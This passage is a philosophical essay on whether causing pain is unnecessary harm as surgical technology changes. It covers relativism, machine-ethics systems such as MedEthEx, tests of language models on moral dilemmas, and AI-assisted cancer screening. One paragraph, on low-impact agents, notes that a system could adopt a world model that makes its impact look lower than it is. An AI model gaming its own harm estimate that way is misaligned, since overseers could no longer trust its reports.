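Harman's own example of real relativism comes very close to the rule. He thinks that a typical middle-class American is subject to a demand not to inflict needless suffering on animals. Relying on the philosopher Richard Brandt's account of Hopi morality, he thinks that a typical Hopi is not, and that neither of them accepts a deeper principle that would explain why. Brandt may have misunderstood the Hopi, but Harman's argument needs only some pair of people like this. It has two premises:

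1. A moral demand applies to a person only if he accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance of the facts, poor reasoning or some mental defect.
2. Two people can accept different demands "all the way down" without any such failing.

One objection is that something must explain why the demand applies to one person and not the other, so a more general principle must cover them both. Harman replies that this principle may be the requirement to be rational, rather than a moral principle, and that what it is rational for people to accept depends partly on what they already accept.

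That reply makes relativism coherent, but the first premise has consequences that are hard to accept. Harman believes that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain and have made no mistake of fact or logic. On his view, the demand not to kill does not apply to them. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who was indifferent to pain and had made no such mistake would have no duty to spare his patients pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) notes that many would say a moral judgment can apply to someone whether or not he is motivated to follow it.

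### Wrong acts and blame

Some apparent relativism is only a reluctance to blame people. A doctor who operated on a paralysed newborn in 1980 without a proper anaesthetic acted wrongly, because he had a gentler option. But his teachers had taught him to do it, and few people would blame him as much as they would blame a doctor who did it now. Blame depends on what a person could be expected to know, how hard it would have been to act differently, and why the person acted.

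A person can also deserve blame without having done unnecessary harm. Suppose a surgeon in 1850 withholds ether from a patient out of spite. Nobody knows it, but the patient's lungs are so diseased that ether would have killed him. The patient is better off without the ether, but the surgeon is still to blame for his spite.

### Four surgeons

The following cases are invented. In 1840 a surgeon amputates a conscious patient's leg. In 1850 another surgeon has ether and knows how to give it, but he distrusts it and refuses it to a woman who asks for it before the same operation. A surgeon today amputates without anaesthetic because his supplies have run out through no fault of his own and the patient will die if he waits. Another surgeon today works in a hospital where everyone cuts open abscesses without numbing the skin. The hospital has the drugs, but his teachers never used them for this,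 and the patients expect pain and don't complain.

| View | 1840, no anaesthetic | 1850, refuses ether | Today, supplies gone | Today, follows the custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principle is fixed | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| A practice must complete the principle | Not wrong | Wrong for an amputation, perhaps not for a tooth | Not wrong | Wrong, since no reasonable way of completing the rule allows it |
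| Particularism | Not wrong | Wrong, unless some further detail justifies the refusal | Not wrong | Wrong, because the pain serves no purpose |
| Technology changes moral concepts | Not wrong | Less clear, because attitudes to pain were changing | Not wrong | Wrong by the standards most surgeons now share |
| Relativism, judging each surgeon by his own society | Not wrong | Depends on that society's basic standards | Not wrong | Not wrong if its basic standards allow needless pain |

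Every view excuses the surgeons who had no anaesthetic, so those two cases can't help us choose between the views. The patient today has a complaint that the patient in 1840 lacked, but it is against whoever let the supplies run out.

The surgeon who refused ether in 1850 was adding to the woman's danger as well as her pain, judging by the death rates Simpson had published two years earlier. No way of weighing pain against risk would justify his refusal. He might be less to blame if he had good reason for his distrust, such as deaths he had seen himself. If she had wanted a tooth out, he could have argued that ether added a small risk of death to spare her a short pain, and the views would have differed more.

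Relativists and everyone else disagree about the surgeon who follows the custom, though less sharply than the table suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that relativists need to say whether right and wrong depend on what people think their moral code requires or on what its fundamental standards imply. If the surgeons in this hospital agree that patients should not suffer needlessly, and have just never thought about abscesses, a relativist can call the custom wrong by their own standards and call it progress when they stop. A relativist has to excuse the custom only if the surgeons see nothing wrong with needless pain.

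Some relativists hold that a moral judgment is true or false by the standards of whoever makes it. An outsider could then truly say that even those surgeons were doing wrong, but the surgeons could also truly reply that they were not.

### When a tool shapes the standard

Even a critic who rejects relativism may have learned her standards from the practice she is judging. Swierstra argues in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts* that morals develop together with the technologies they are supposed to guide. By the dominant standards of the 1950s, the contraceptive pill looked dangerous because it would let women ignore rules about chastity and would undermine men's authority over them. Swierstra thinks the people who feared the pill predicted its effects correctly. But the pill also helped change sexual morality, and most people now see those effects as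 liberation. Someone who approves of the pill today may therefore be using a standard that the pill helped create.

The worry is weaker for deaths and injuries than for cases where a new tool changes what people object to. People thought it bad to die on an operating table long before chloroform, so they could count the deaths chloroform caused and judge it by a standard it had not created.

Sullins, in *Ethical trust in the context of robot assisted surgery*, writes that traditional surgery on the thyroid, a gland in the neck, has a high success rate but leaves a large scar at the base of the neck. With a robot, a surgeon can reach the gland through an opening further down, where the scar is easier to live with. The robotic operation may slightly increase the risk of serious complications, and nobody knew its twenty-year survival rate when Sullins was writing. He suspects that it came about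 more because robots made it possible, manufacturers wanted a market and patients wanted a better-looking result than because surgeons thought it superior.

Sullins asks whether robotic surgery is a case of *reverse adaptation*, in which people change important norms and social arrangements to suit a technology's limits instead of making designers adapt the technology to those norms and arrangements. American regulators approved the da Vinci surgical robot in 2000. By 2013, according to its manufacturer, surgeons were using it for 87% of prostate removals and 27% of hysterectomies for benign conditions. A robot costs well over a million dollars, and Sullins expects hospitals that own one to use it more than they should. He also warns that surgeons may lose skills and that robots are displacing work on other techniques, including some that hospitals in poorer countries could afford.

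The manufacturer's figures don't establish reverse adaptation, since surgeons might have switched because the robot was better. Sullins acknowledges that researchers disagreed about the robot's safety and benefits, and he advises patients to "trust but verify". But he describes how a tool could become necessary without ever having been an improvement.

Suppose a practised surgeon does 30 units of harm in a certain operation, whether she uses a robot or the traditional method. The robot costs 4 units more, which is within an acceptable limit of 5. At first, the traditional operation does no unnecessary harm. The hospital buys the robot anyway and trains its new surgeons on it. Ten years later, few of them have practised the traditional operation, and they do 45 units of harm when they try it. The robot still does 30, so the traditional operation now does 15 units of unnecessary harm. The surgeons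 should now use the robot, as the rule requires, but only because the hospital let the traditional operation get worse. If the robot breaks down, a patient who can't wait will suffer the extra 15 units.

Losing the older method can also make it harder to discover that replacing it was a mistake. The trial that found worse survival after keyhole surgery for cervical cancer needed surgeons who could still do the open operation well. If every surgeon had switched to keyhole surgery and lost that skill, researchers could not have made a fair comparison, and patients could not have gone back to the open operation.

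People can use the rule to criticise the hospital if they apply it to the decision to buy the robot as well as to each operation. When the hospital bought the robot, it could also have kept some surgeons in practice at the traditional operation. If that would have cost little, the harm patients suffer when the robot breaks down is unnecessary, even though no surgeon did anything wrong on the day.

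### Coping without a fixed standard

Applying the rule earlier doesn't settle which standards to use. Swierstra warns against two ways of choosing. *Moral presentism* favours today's morals over those of the future, and so rules out the possibility that our children will have learned something. *Moral futurism* instead assumes that later morals must be better. He thinks both are forms of relativism, but he also rejects *foundationalism*, the search for principles so basic that time can't affect them, because he thinks it discourages people from learning.

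He recommends "coping" instead. Parents of a teenager negotiate, try things out and change their minds about how to treat her, rather than reaching a single verdict. Similarly, people can imagine how a technology might change their lives and morals, and use the contrast to question both their present values and the ones they might come to hold.

The philosopher Julia Hermann gives an example in Justice Everywhere's *The Need for Technomoral Resilience*. A nurse whose care home has acquired a robot for lifting patients tries it on particular tasks with her colleagues and the residents, instead of refusing to use it or simply accepting it. Together they watch how it affects privacy and trust, and work out which of its features should change. Asking for changes to the robot is the opposite of reverse adaptation.

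This is good advice, but it doesn't explain what makes a change of mind an improvement. Two care homes could both follow it conscientiously and reach opposite conclusions about privacy. It also leaves unclear whether the surgeon who follows the custom acts wrongly, unless coping includes some commitment to sparing people pain. Swierstra seems to have such a commitment. On his account, morality starts from people's experience that they can be hurt and can thrive, which lets them see that others can too. This starting point guides moral judgment much as a principle would, though it isn't one.

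### Progress as solving problems

Philip Kitcher (2012) gives a more definite account of improvement in *Précis of The Ethical Project*. He thinks our ancestors developed ethics as a "social technology" for living together, originally to remedy *altruism failures*, in which one member of a group ignores the wishes and feelings of another. On his account, ethics progresses by solving problems rather than by approaching a final set of truths. Engineers similarly improved transport by solving problems with existing vehicles and roads, without aiming for an ideal vehicle.

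Kitcher's main example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman did so but felt uneasy. Kitcher sees no sign that Woolman had discovered a moral fact the way a physicist discovers X-rays. Woolman became confident that slavery was wrong only after long arguments with other people, and he spent most of his adult life persuading them to oppose it.

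This account has a good answer to the worry about circularity. Surgical patients suffered severe pain before anyone had heard of ether, so people can judge ether by whether it relieved that pain, rather than by standards they adopted afterwards. They can also ask whether a robot solves a problem that patients already had, or one that the hospital has only because it bought the robot.

Kitcher's account runs into difficulty when solving one problem makes another worse, which he calls *functional conflict*. Chloroform, for example, relieved pain but carried some risk of death. Kitcher rejects both the strict view that a change is progress only if nothing gets worse and the lax view that any gain is enough. People have to deliberate about the balance, and he accepts that some traditions may go on making progress forever without agreeing.

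They also have to notice the problem. Kitcher (2022) distinguishes *problems of exclusion*, in which others ignore the complaints of the oppressed, from *problems of false consciousness*, in which the oppressed accept their society's judgments and don't protest. The patients with abscesses are in something like the second position. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher's remedy is a conversation that includes the perspective of everyone affected. But a newborn can't take part, and someone who speaks for him must already think his pain matters.

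So it matters what ethics is supposed to fix. If its function is to prevent the social trouble that altruism failures cause, a silent patient's pain is hardly a problem, because it causes no trouble. If its function is to remedy the failures themselves, Kitcher can condemn the custom, but he then relies on something very like the rule against unnecessary harm. History alone may not support the second reading. *Morality's Dark Past* (2012), a reply to Kitcher, argues that since complex societies arose, norms have served exploitation and oppression more than social peace.

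### One standard for every setting

A defender of the fixed principle can say that how someone came to hold a belief does not determine whether it is true. A boy who learned arithmetic from a calculator can still find that the calculator is faulty. Likewise, surgeons who learned their values in a hospital can still criticise its customs, because "avoid unnecessary harm" applies to the hospital whether or not anyone there accepts it. This reply allows the clearest verdict on the surgeon who follows the custom, but people still need some way of knowing what the principle requires when their tools may have influenced their judgment.

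One partial check is to judge a tool both by the values people held before it arrived and by those they hold now. Ether for amputations passes both times, since patients in 1840 dreaded the pain as much as anyone does today. This agreement means that ether's supporters aren't relying on a standard that ether created, although it doesn't prove them right, because both periods could share a prejudice.

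The pill passes by today's dominant values but fails by those of the 1950s. The older values may have been mistaken, so this doesn't count against the pill, but its defenders need an argument that doesn't just appeal to what most people now think. They have one, because women who feared an unwanted pregnancy had a problem before the pill existed, whatever their society thought of it.

The thyroid operation is a harder case. Patients may always have disliked the scar, but before the robot they had to accept it to be cured, and now some will accept a little more danger to avoid it. Nobody has shown how to find the correct trade-off between scars and danger, if there is one. Letting each patient decide is still the best policy, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because a patient may mind the scar as much as she does because of an advertisement for the robot.

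## What a machine would need in order to follow the rule

Surgeons and patients who disagree about a scar can argue about what they want and why, but a machine told to "avoid unnecessary harm" has only what its designers gave it and what it learned in training. Somebody has to work out what the words require before the machine can act on them. That work is part of *machine ethics*, the study of how artificial systems could act on moral considerations. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues counted 48 such systems in 49 papers, some built and others only designed. They left out systems like aircraft autopilots, which are designed to be safe but do no moral reasoning.

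### What the sentence leaves out

To apply the rule, a machine needs a list of the things it could do, a prediction of the harm each would cause, and a way to compare different harms, such as a scar and a risk of death. It also needs a way to detect when a new tool has changed the answer.

*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) shows that even listing a robot's responsibilities takes work. In one example, a care robot can't climb stairs, so it can't be responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above. But if it can detect the fall, it may be responsible for phoning for help. A robot could therefore gain a new duty by getting a better microphone, much as a woman who can't swim gains a duty to help a drowning person when she has a boat.

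If nobody has listed a gentler act among a machine's options, the machine will find no alternative to a harmful one. People also often excuse harm by saying they had no alternative. In *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics*, Parthemore and Whitby cite Jean-Paul Sartre's view that people who say this have nearly always failed to see an alternative or refused to admit there was one. Parthemore and Whitby argue that anyone who would reject this excuse from a machine should reject it from people too.

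Hutler and colleagues propose a *harm ontology*, a structured catalogue of the ways people can get hurt, to help machines predict harm. One of them is building it as a network that links the features of objects to the vulnerabilities of particular people. A cleaning robot that bumps a healthy person's toe does no real harm, but one that knocks away an old man's walking stick may injure him badly. The catalogue also includes distress, lost money and damaged reputations, which are hard to detect with a camera.

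A surgical robot must also treat the planned incision differently from a nicked artery. Hutler and colleagues describe the incision in one sentence as an acceptable harm and in another as no harm. Both descriptions allow today's operation, but only the first lets the machine take new tools into account. If the long incision for removing a gallbladder counts as no harm, keyhole surgery doesn't reduce harm, and the machine has no basis for choosing it. Designers should therefore have the machine count harms even when they are unavoidable.

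Hutler and colleagues want robots to follow the principle "do no harm", which is stricter than the rule against unnecessary harm. It favours the safest treatment even when a riskier one could do more good, so a robot following it would advise against a risky operation to save a limb. The rule against unnecessary harm would allow the operation, because doing nothing would not save the limb. They also hold that a doctor may hand a task to a robot only if she reasonably believes that it won't violate her own obligations. New evidence can change those obligations quickly. After the 2018 trial of surgery for cervical cancer, a surgeon who had read the results could hardly hand the choice of operation to a machine that still assumed survival was the same for each operation.

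### Learning a principle from scored cases

In the mid-2000s the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built MedEthEx, a program that advised health workers on one kind of dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored each choice on three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm (non-maleficence) and to do good (beneficence). Scores ran from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

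The Andersons' scheme allowed only 18 distinct cases. They gave the program the right answers to four of them, taken from published work in bioethics. They also gave it the same four with the right and wrong choices swapped, as examples of mistakes. The program compared two choices by subtracting one set of scores from the other. It started from the hypothesis that every choice is better than every other, then added conditions until the hypothesis fitted all the right answers and none of the mistakes. In the other 14 cases, the resulting principle also gave the answers that the Andersons expected ethicists to agree on.

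Under the principle, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate non-maleficence to any degree or seriously violate beneficence. The Andersons believed nobody had stated this principle before.

In a hypothetical case, a man whose stomach ulcer keeps returning refuses tablets, partly because of an irrational fear of swallowing them, so his decision is not fully autonomous. The ulcer is painful but not dangerous. In 1970 the tablets are antacids, which would give him some relief. In 1995 they include antibiotics, which would probably cure him.

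| Year and tablets | Choice | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Does the principle favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970, antacids | Accept the refusal | +1 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| 1970, antacids | Try again | −1 | 0 | +1 | No |
| 1995, antibiotics | Accept the refusal | +1 | 0 | −2 | No |
| 1995, antibiotics | Try again | −1 | 0 | +2 | Yes |

The principle is the same in both years, but the verdict changes because the man now misses out on a cure if the health worker accepts his refusal. A person has to read the research and change the program's −1 to −2. Until then, the health worker will still get the advice to accept the refusal. Someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. With ulcers, strong evidence for antibiotics came nine years after the first report of the bacterium.

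People also choose which column a score goes in. Suppose a new drug is only slightly better than the old one, so that going without it scores −1. The principle requires accepting the refusal if that score counts as a lost benefit, but trying again if it counts as a harm, because any violation of non-maleficence is enough. The choice depends on the baseline, as it did for the pharmacist who supplied part of a dose.

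The Andersons used the same principle in EthEl, a system that reminded elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and the number of hours before that harm would occur. EthEl raised the relevant scores as the hours passed, and alerted the doctor if a patient ignored reminders for too long. The doctor would still have had to enter new figures for a new medicine.

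Hutler and colleagues support combining explicit principles with learning from cases in this way. But they doubt that a robot should apply the principle MedEthEx learned, because the robot would have to judge whether a patient's decision was autonomous and then challenge it. A nurse may have the standing to do that even if a robot lacks it.

### Fixed, flexible and learned meanings

MedEthEx left people to decide what "harm" meant. The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that any machine that has to interpret such words itself faces a *trilemma*, a choice among three unsatisfactory options. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, sets them out as follows:

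- **Fixed meanings.** Programmers define every moral term strictly, and the machine behaves in ways that people find mechanical or inhuman. Arvan considers a rule that forbids physically damaging anyone who is not damaging someone else. A surgical robot with that rule could never make an incision.
- **Flexible meanings.** The machine may choose among interpretations, but people disagree about which are correct, and it may find one that excuses something terrible. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer bound to protect humans from harm decides to enslave them for their own good.
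- **Learned meanings.** The machine picks up meanings from human behaviour, including bad behaviour, and may reproduce human failings on a larger scale.

The word "unnecessary" raises all three problems. If programmers define unnecessary harm as "operating without an anaesthetic", the machine will condemn a ship's surgeon who has run out of anaesthetic. If the machine may choose how to describe the goal, it can describe the goal so narrowly that only the harmful act achieves it. And a machine trained on hospital records from 1980 would learn that surgeons needn't give newborns proper anaesthesia.

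A designer can avoid part of the first problem by keeping the general rule fixed and letting the facts vary. The rule's three conditions work this way, and would excuse the ship's surgeon. The machine would still have to interpret "harm" and "acceptable", which have the same open texture as "vehicle" in law. Arvan hopes machines will do this the way he thinks people do, by imagining possible pasts and futures and negotiating with others over what a principle should mean. He expects machines to be more reliable at it because they can process more information. This would help a machine foresee a patient's regret, but surgeons and patients in 1854 disagreed about chloroform even though they could all imagine both the pain and the death.

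### When a learned concept stops fitting

Before surgeons used muscle relaxants, a patient who felt severe pain would usually move or cry out. A machine trained on records from that time might learn to measure pain by movement, which would work fairly well for those patients. But it would score an operation on a paralysed newborn as painless, because the newborn could not move.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. *CoinRun* (2023) defines it as a change in conditions so great that once-valid concepts and definitions no longer hold. Typically, a finer picture of the world replaces a rough one, and one old category corresponds to several new ones. "Patients who lie still" once described people who were comfortable, but it later included people who were paralysed and in pain.

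In his slides *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. His loyalties were compatible until Yugoslavia broke up, and nothing in them determined which he should give up. Armstrong also lists successive theories in physics, from Aristotle's elements to quantum mechanics, because a machine that learns a better theory has to carry its old concepts over into the new one.

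He and others propose a remedy called *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept safely to situations the training did not cover. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) argues that this requires continual retraining on new data while the system is in use. Another approach is to train several models and then pick one. Suppose one model measures pain by movement and another by stress hormones, and their results match for every patient in the old records. When their results differ for the paralysed newborn, the difference is a warning that a concept may have splintered, and a doctor can decide which model to trust.

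With the newborn, the doctor can look for better evidence of pain. But if the machine had learned to recognise death from records made before ventilators, she could not use better evidence to decide which sign to trust. People would have to choose, and retraining would only teach the machine their choice.

*Low impact agency* (2023) discusses systems designed to change the world as little as possible. Such a system has to use its own model of the world to calculate both the baseline and how far it has departed from it. Revising the model can change what counts as a low impact, and the system may gain by adopting a model that makes its impact look low when it isn't. A hospital should therefore have someone other than the machine check its estimates of the harm it does.

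### Adjusting to an unfamiliar situation

In a new situation, a machine could rely less on any moral theory that works badly there. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) score every act under each theory, weight the scores by how many people support the theory, and then reduce a theory's weight where the circumstances make it unreliable.

Szabo and Modgil's example is FROBO, a firefighting robot that can deal with only one of two burning hospital rooms. One contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains insulin that many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues. A simple rule about saving people in immediate danger favours the patient. Utilitarianism favours the insulin if the blockade lasts, but FROBO has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether it will. They therefore multiply utilitarianism's weight for the insulin room by 0.1.

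Suppose that utilitarianism scores saving the insulin at 50 and saving the patient at 10, that the rule scores them at 0 and 20, and that each has half the support. Saving the insulin then totals 25 and saving the patient 15, so FROBO saves the insulin. Now suppose the reduction leaves the two weights for the insulin room at 0.05 and 0.5. Once FROBO rescales them to add up to 1, the insulin's total drops to about 4.5, and FROBO saves the patient.

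This method can rank one act above another even when every theory prefers the second. Szabo and Modgil call this a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a fault. But the reversal may mean that the reduction is in the wrong place. FROBO's uncertainty is about how long the blockade will last, which is a question of fact. A utilitarian can allow for this uncertainty by considering several possible lengths and how likely each is, although FROBO might not have time for that either.

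In another of Szabo and Modgil's examples, a self-driving car in a simulated tunnel must either hit three pedestrians or swerve into the wall and probably kill its passenger. People judge that it should swerve. But the real tunnel is wide enough for the car to slide along the wall instead, which might injure the passenger and would seriously injure one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil suggest that the fatal swerve is then no longer strictly required, even if sliding does more harm overall. The rule against unnecessary harm doesn't explain this, because it compares total harm regardless of who suffers it. A designer who wants the car's decisions to depend on who is harmed needs a further principle about what one person may have to bear for others.

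### Local norms and changing ones

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, think the designer has been wrong to look for one standard that fits every situation. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. In their *appropriateness framework*, the test is whether an AI system behaves as a particular community expects in a particular role. For example, a mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from one that provides technical support. They report no experiment and base their argument on work on cultural evolution, institutions and interacting agents.

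It gives designers four principles. A system should have detailed information about where it is and whom it serves, communities should be able to shape its norms, it should keep learning from approval and disapproval, and users, companies and regulators should share authority over it. This approach suits disagreements about how much weight to give competing considerations. For example, if two hospitals accept different reductions in survival in exchange for a gentler operation, each could have a machine that respects that hospital's limit.

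It works much less well for the hospital that cuts open abscesses without numbing the skin. A machine that learned from how staff and patients there react would follow the custom. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes", and accept that societies can defend widely held condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes. But that reply doesn't cover the hospital's custom, which is far less extreme.

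Better information can settle some disagreements, including many in the history of surgery, such as the dispute over ulcers. Others come from incompatible values. One proposal accepts that values differ but looks for principles that a fair process would produce. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, attributes this proposal to Gabriel and Keeling and objects that it only moves the difficulty to deciding which process is fair.

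A machine that faithfully follows today's norms may slow down changes in them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero study this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), using equations and a simulated population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values that lags behind her actual values, and its influence pulls her back towards that model. Meanwhile, the values that work best in her surroundings drift, and sometimes jump when a new technology arrives.

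In a simplified version with one value and no friends or random variation, let *V* be the user's value, *M* the assistant's model of it and *E* the value that suits her surroundings. With invented rates, each step goes as follows:

- *V* becomes *V* + 0.1(*E* − *V*) + 0.5(*M* − *V*)
- *M* becomes 0.95*M* + 0.05*V*

All three start at 0, and then a new technology moves *E* to 1. After ten steps the user has reached about 0.21, compared with about 0.65 without the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call the danger *value lock-in* and conclude that adaptive assistants would be safer than those that hold users to an old model.

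Their simulation has no data from real users, and a value can suit its surroundings without being right. They acknowledge that people may have a moral duty to resist some social changes. In a society that farmed with ploughs, the value that "worked best" might have been that women should stay at home, and an assistant that slowed people in adopting that value would have done some good.

Großmann points out that an AI system's actions may also change the values by which people will later judge it, which he calls *performative target shift*. He distinguishes this from the problem of unknown facts. An example of the second problem is an AI system that might help a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. A fixed principle handles this example easily because the danger is a new fact, but from then on the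 system needs to know about the pathogen to avoid doing harm.

### Testing language models

Designers now most want to test large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and take instructions in ordinary sentences. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, gave ten of these models 90 dilemmas, including runaway trolleys, overcrowded lifeboats and scarce medical care. Each model first chose without guidance and then with a ranked list of moral rules. One list put avoiding direct physical harm to humans above reducing the total number harmed, while another put reducing total harm first. The researchers recorded one answer at the most predictable setting and ten with random variation, and counted a refusal as choosing whatever would happen if nobody acted.

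Without guidance, nine of the ten models put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing overall harm. All ten changed their answers to some extent when given a list, but several did not keep to its order, such as humans before animals and animals before robots. They also followed bans, such as the one on killing, more reliably than they minimised harm, which matters because the rule against unnecessary harm depends on comparing outcomes. All ten were small, with at most 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the most capable systems may do better.

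CORDA does not show whether a model would change its verdict when the available tools change, because it varies the moral priorities instead. Every dilemma also lists possible acts and their consequences, so the models don't have to look for options or predict harms.

A test of whether a machine follows the rule would keep the priorities fixed and change the tools. It could describe an urgent amputation on a conscious patient and ask whether the surgeon caused unnecessary harm. One version would put an anaesthetic in the next room, and another would put the nearest supply a month away. A third would put a new scanner in the next room, which should make no difference. The drug should have an invented name and properties, because a model trained on thousands of pages about surgery could otherwise repeat the modern rule "use an anaesthetic" without comparing the options. A final version could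 add a trial showing that the drug makes patients much more likely to die, and check whether the model stops judging the harm unnecessary.

### What each view recommends to a designer

If the principle is fixed, the designer's main job is to keep derived rules tied to the facts behind them. A system could store the rule "prefer keyhole surgery for early cervical cancer" with its reason, "because survival is equal". When someone entered the results of the 2018 trial, the system would automatically suspend the rule. MedEthEx had no such link, so a person had to remember which scores a new drug affected.

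On the view that practices complete the principle, the designer should store the weights and limits separately from the facts, with a record of who set them. An engineer has no special authority to decide how many points of survival a smaller scar is worth. The hospital, its patients and whoever pays for the treatment have a better claim to decide, and they can only dispute a number they can see. If a new tool raises a trade-off nobody has considered, the machine should refer it to them.

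A particularist designer would rather train the machine on many well-judged cases. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried this with a small neural network. He trained it on cases of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible answers to some cases outside its training set. He concluded that principles were still needed, partly for revising earlier judgements. Revision is especially important when a new tool appears, because all the training cases may predate it.

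Someone who thinks technology changes moral concepts would watch for measurements that used to agree and no longer do, as with the heart and the brain. The machine could then stop and refer the case to people, including patients' families and others outside the hospital. But referring every disagreement would be slow, and an unconscious patient in an emergency may need a decision before a committee can meet.

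Much of this advice is compatible, since one system could link its rules to facts, show its weights and flag concepts that no longer fit. But the designer of a machine for the hospital with the abscesses still has to choose whether it learns what is appropriate from the staff or applies the general rule. A machine that learns from the staff will help them cut without numbing the skin, while one that applies the general rule will point to the local anaesthetic in the cupboard, even though nobody there has asked for it.

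## How AI systems change what is possible and what actions mean

Some AI systems only point out options that already exist, such as an anaesthetic in a hospital's cupboard. Others create new options, as anaesthetics did, by giving people new ways to find a tumour or cross a city. A respectable way of working can then become an unnecessary harm. These systems may also change what patients take a doctor's words to mean, and what people have in mind when they ask whether a system makes things worse.

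### One reader or two

In Sweden and England, two specialists normally check every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms that scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

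In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and did 44% less reading. Among the first 80,000 women, 1.5% in each group had a false alarm.

A screening method can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. Their results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI narrowly met that standard. Lund University's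 *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 against 93. That is true of the women in the trial, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Does a hospital that still reads mammograms without AI do unnecessary harm? Londoners disagreed about whether chloroform's drawbacks were acceptable, but that is a smaller problem here because using AI takes less of the radiologists' time. It is harder to say whether using AI does less harm. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one is called *overdiagnosis*, and the woman gains nothing from treatment.

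For every 1,000 women in the trial, AI reading found 1.4 more cancers at screening but led to only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced later or never. Let *u* be the share that would never have surfaced, *g* the gain from treating a dangerous cancer early and *t* the harm of treating a harmless one. The extra detection does good on balance if (1 − *u*)*g* > *ut*, or equivalently if *u* < *g*/(*g* + *t*). If *g* is three times *t*, AI reading is better as long as fewer than 75% of the extra cancers are harmless. If *g* equals *t*, the limit is 50%.

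Nobody knows *u*, because the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. An invasive cancer is more worrying than one that has not spread into the surrounding tissue. But small size is weaker evidence of a benefit, because a small cancer could have been caught early or could be growing slowly.

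Many Swedish regions have started using AI in breast screening, according to Lund University, while England is still testing it in a much larger trial. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* explains that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether most mammograms need only one specialist. The researchers want to be sure that AI does not lead to needless recalls or overdiagnosis, according to unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026), a Hong Kong news report.

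The software also changes faster than the evidence about it. MASAI used an older version of its program, so a hospital that buys the newest version is relying on a trial of a different one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers.

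Sánchez notes that malpractice law usually holds doctors to customary care, so a doctor who doesn't use AI is not yet negligent. The appeal judge in the tug case would also have asked what the device costs and what it prevents. On the present evidence, a Swedish region that already has the software could hardly justify returning to double reading, if only because the radiologists' time could help other patients. A hospital elsewhere, with different equipment and patients, still has good reason to wait for the English results.

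### When doctors get used to the help

Comparing doctors' work with and without AI assumes that doctors without it are as good as they were before. A study of colonoscopy casts some doubt on this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Software can now draw a box around a suspected growth on the live picture. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it.

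Budzyń and colleagues, whose 2025 study Zhou reviews, compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced the software with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

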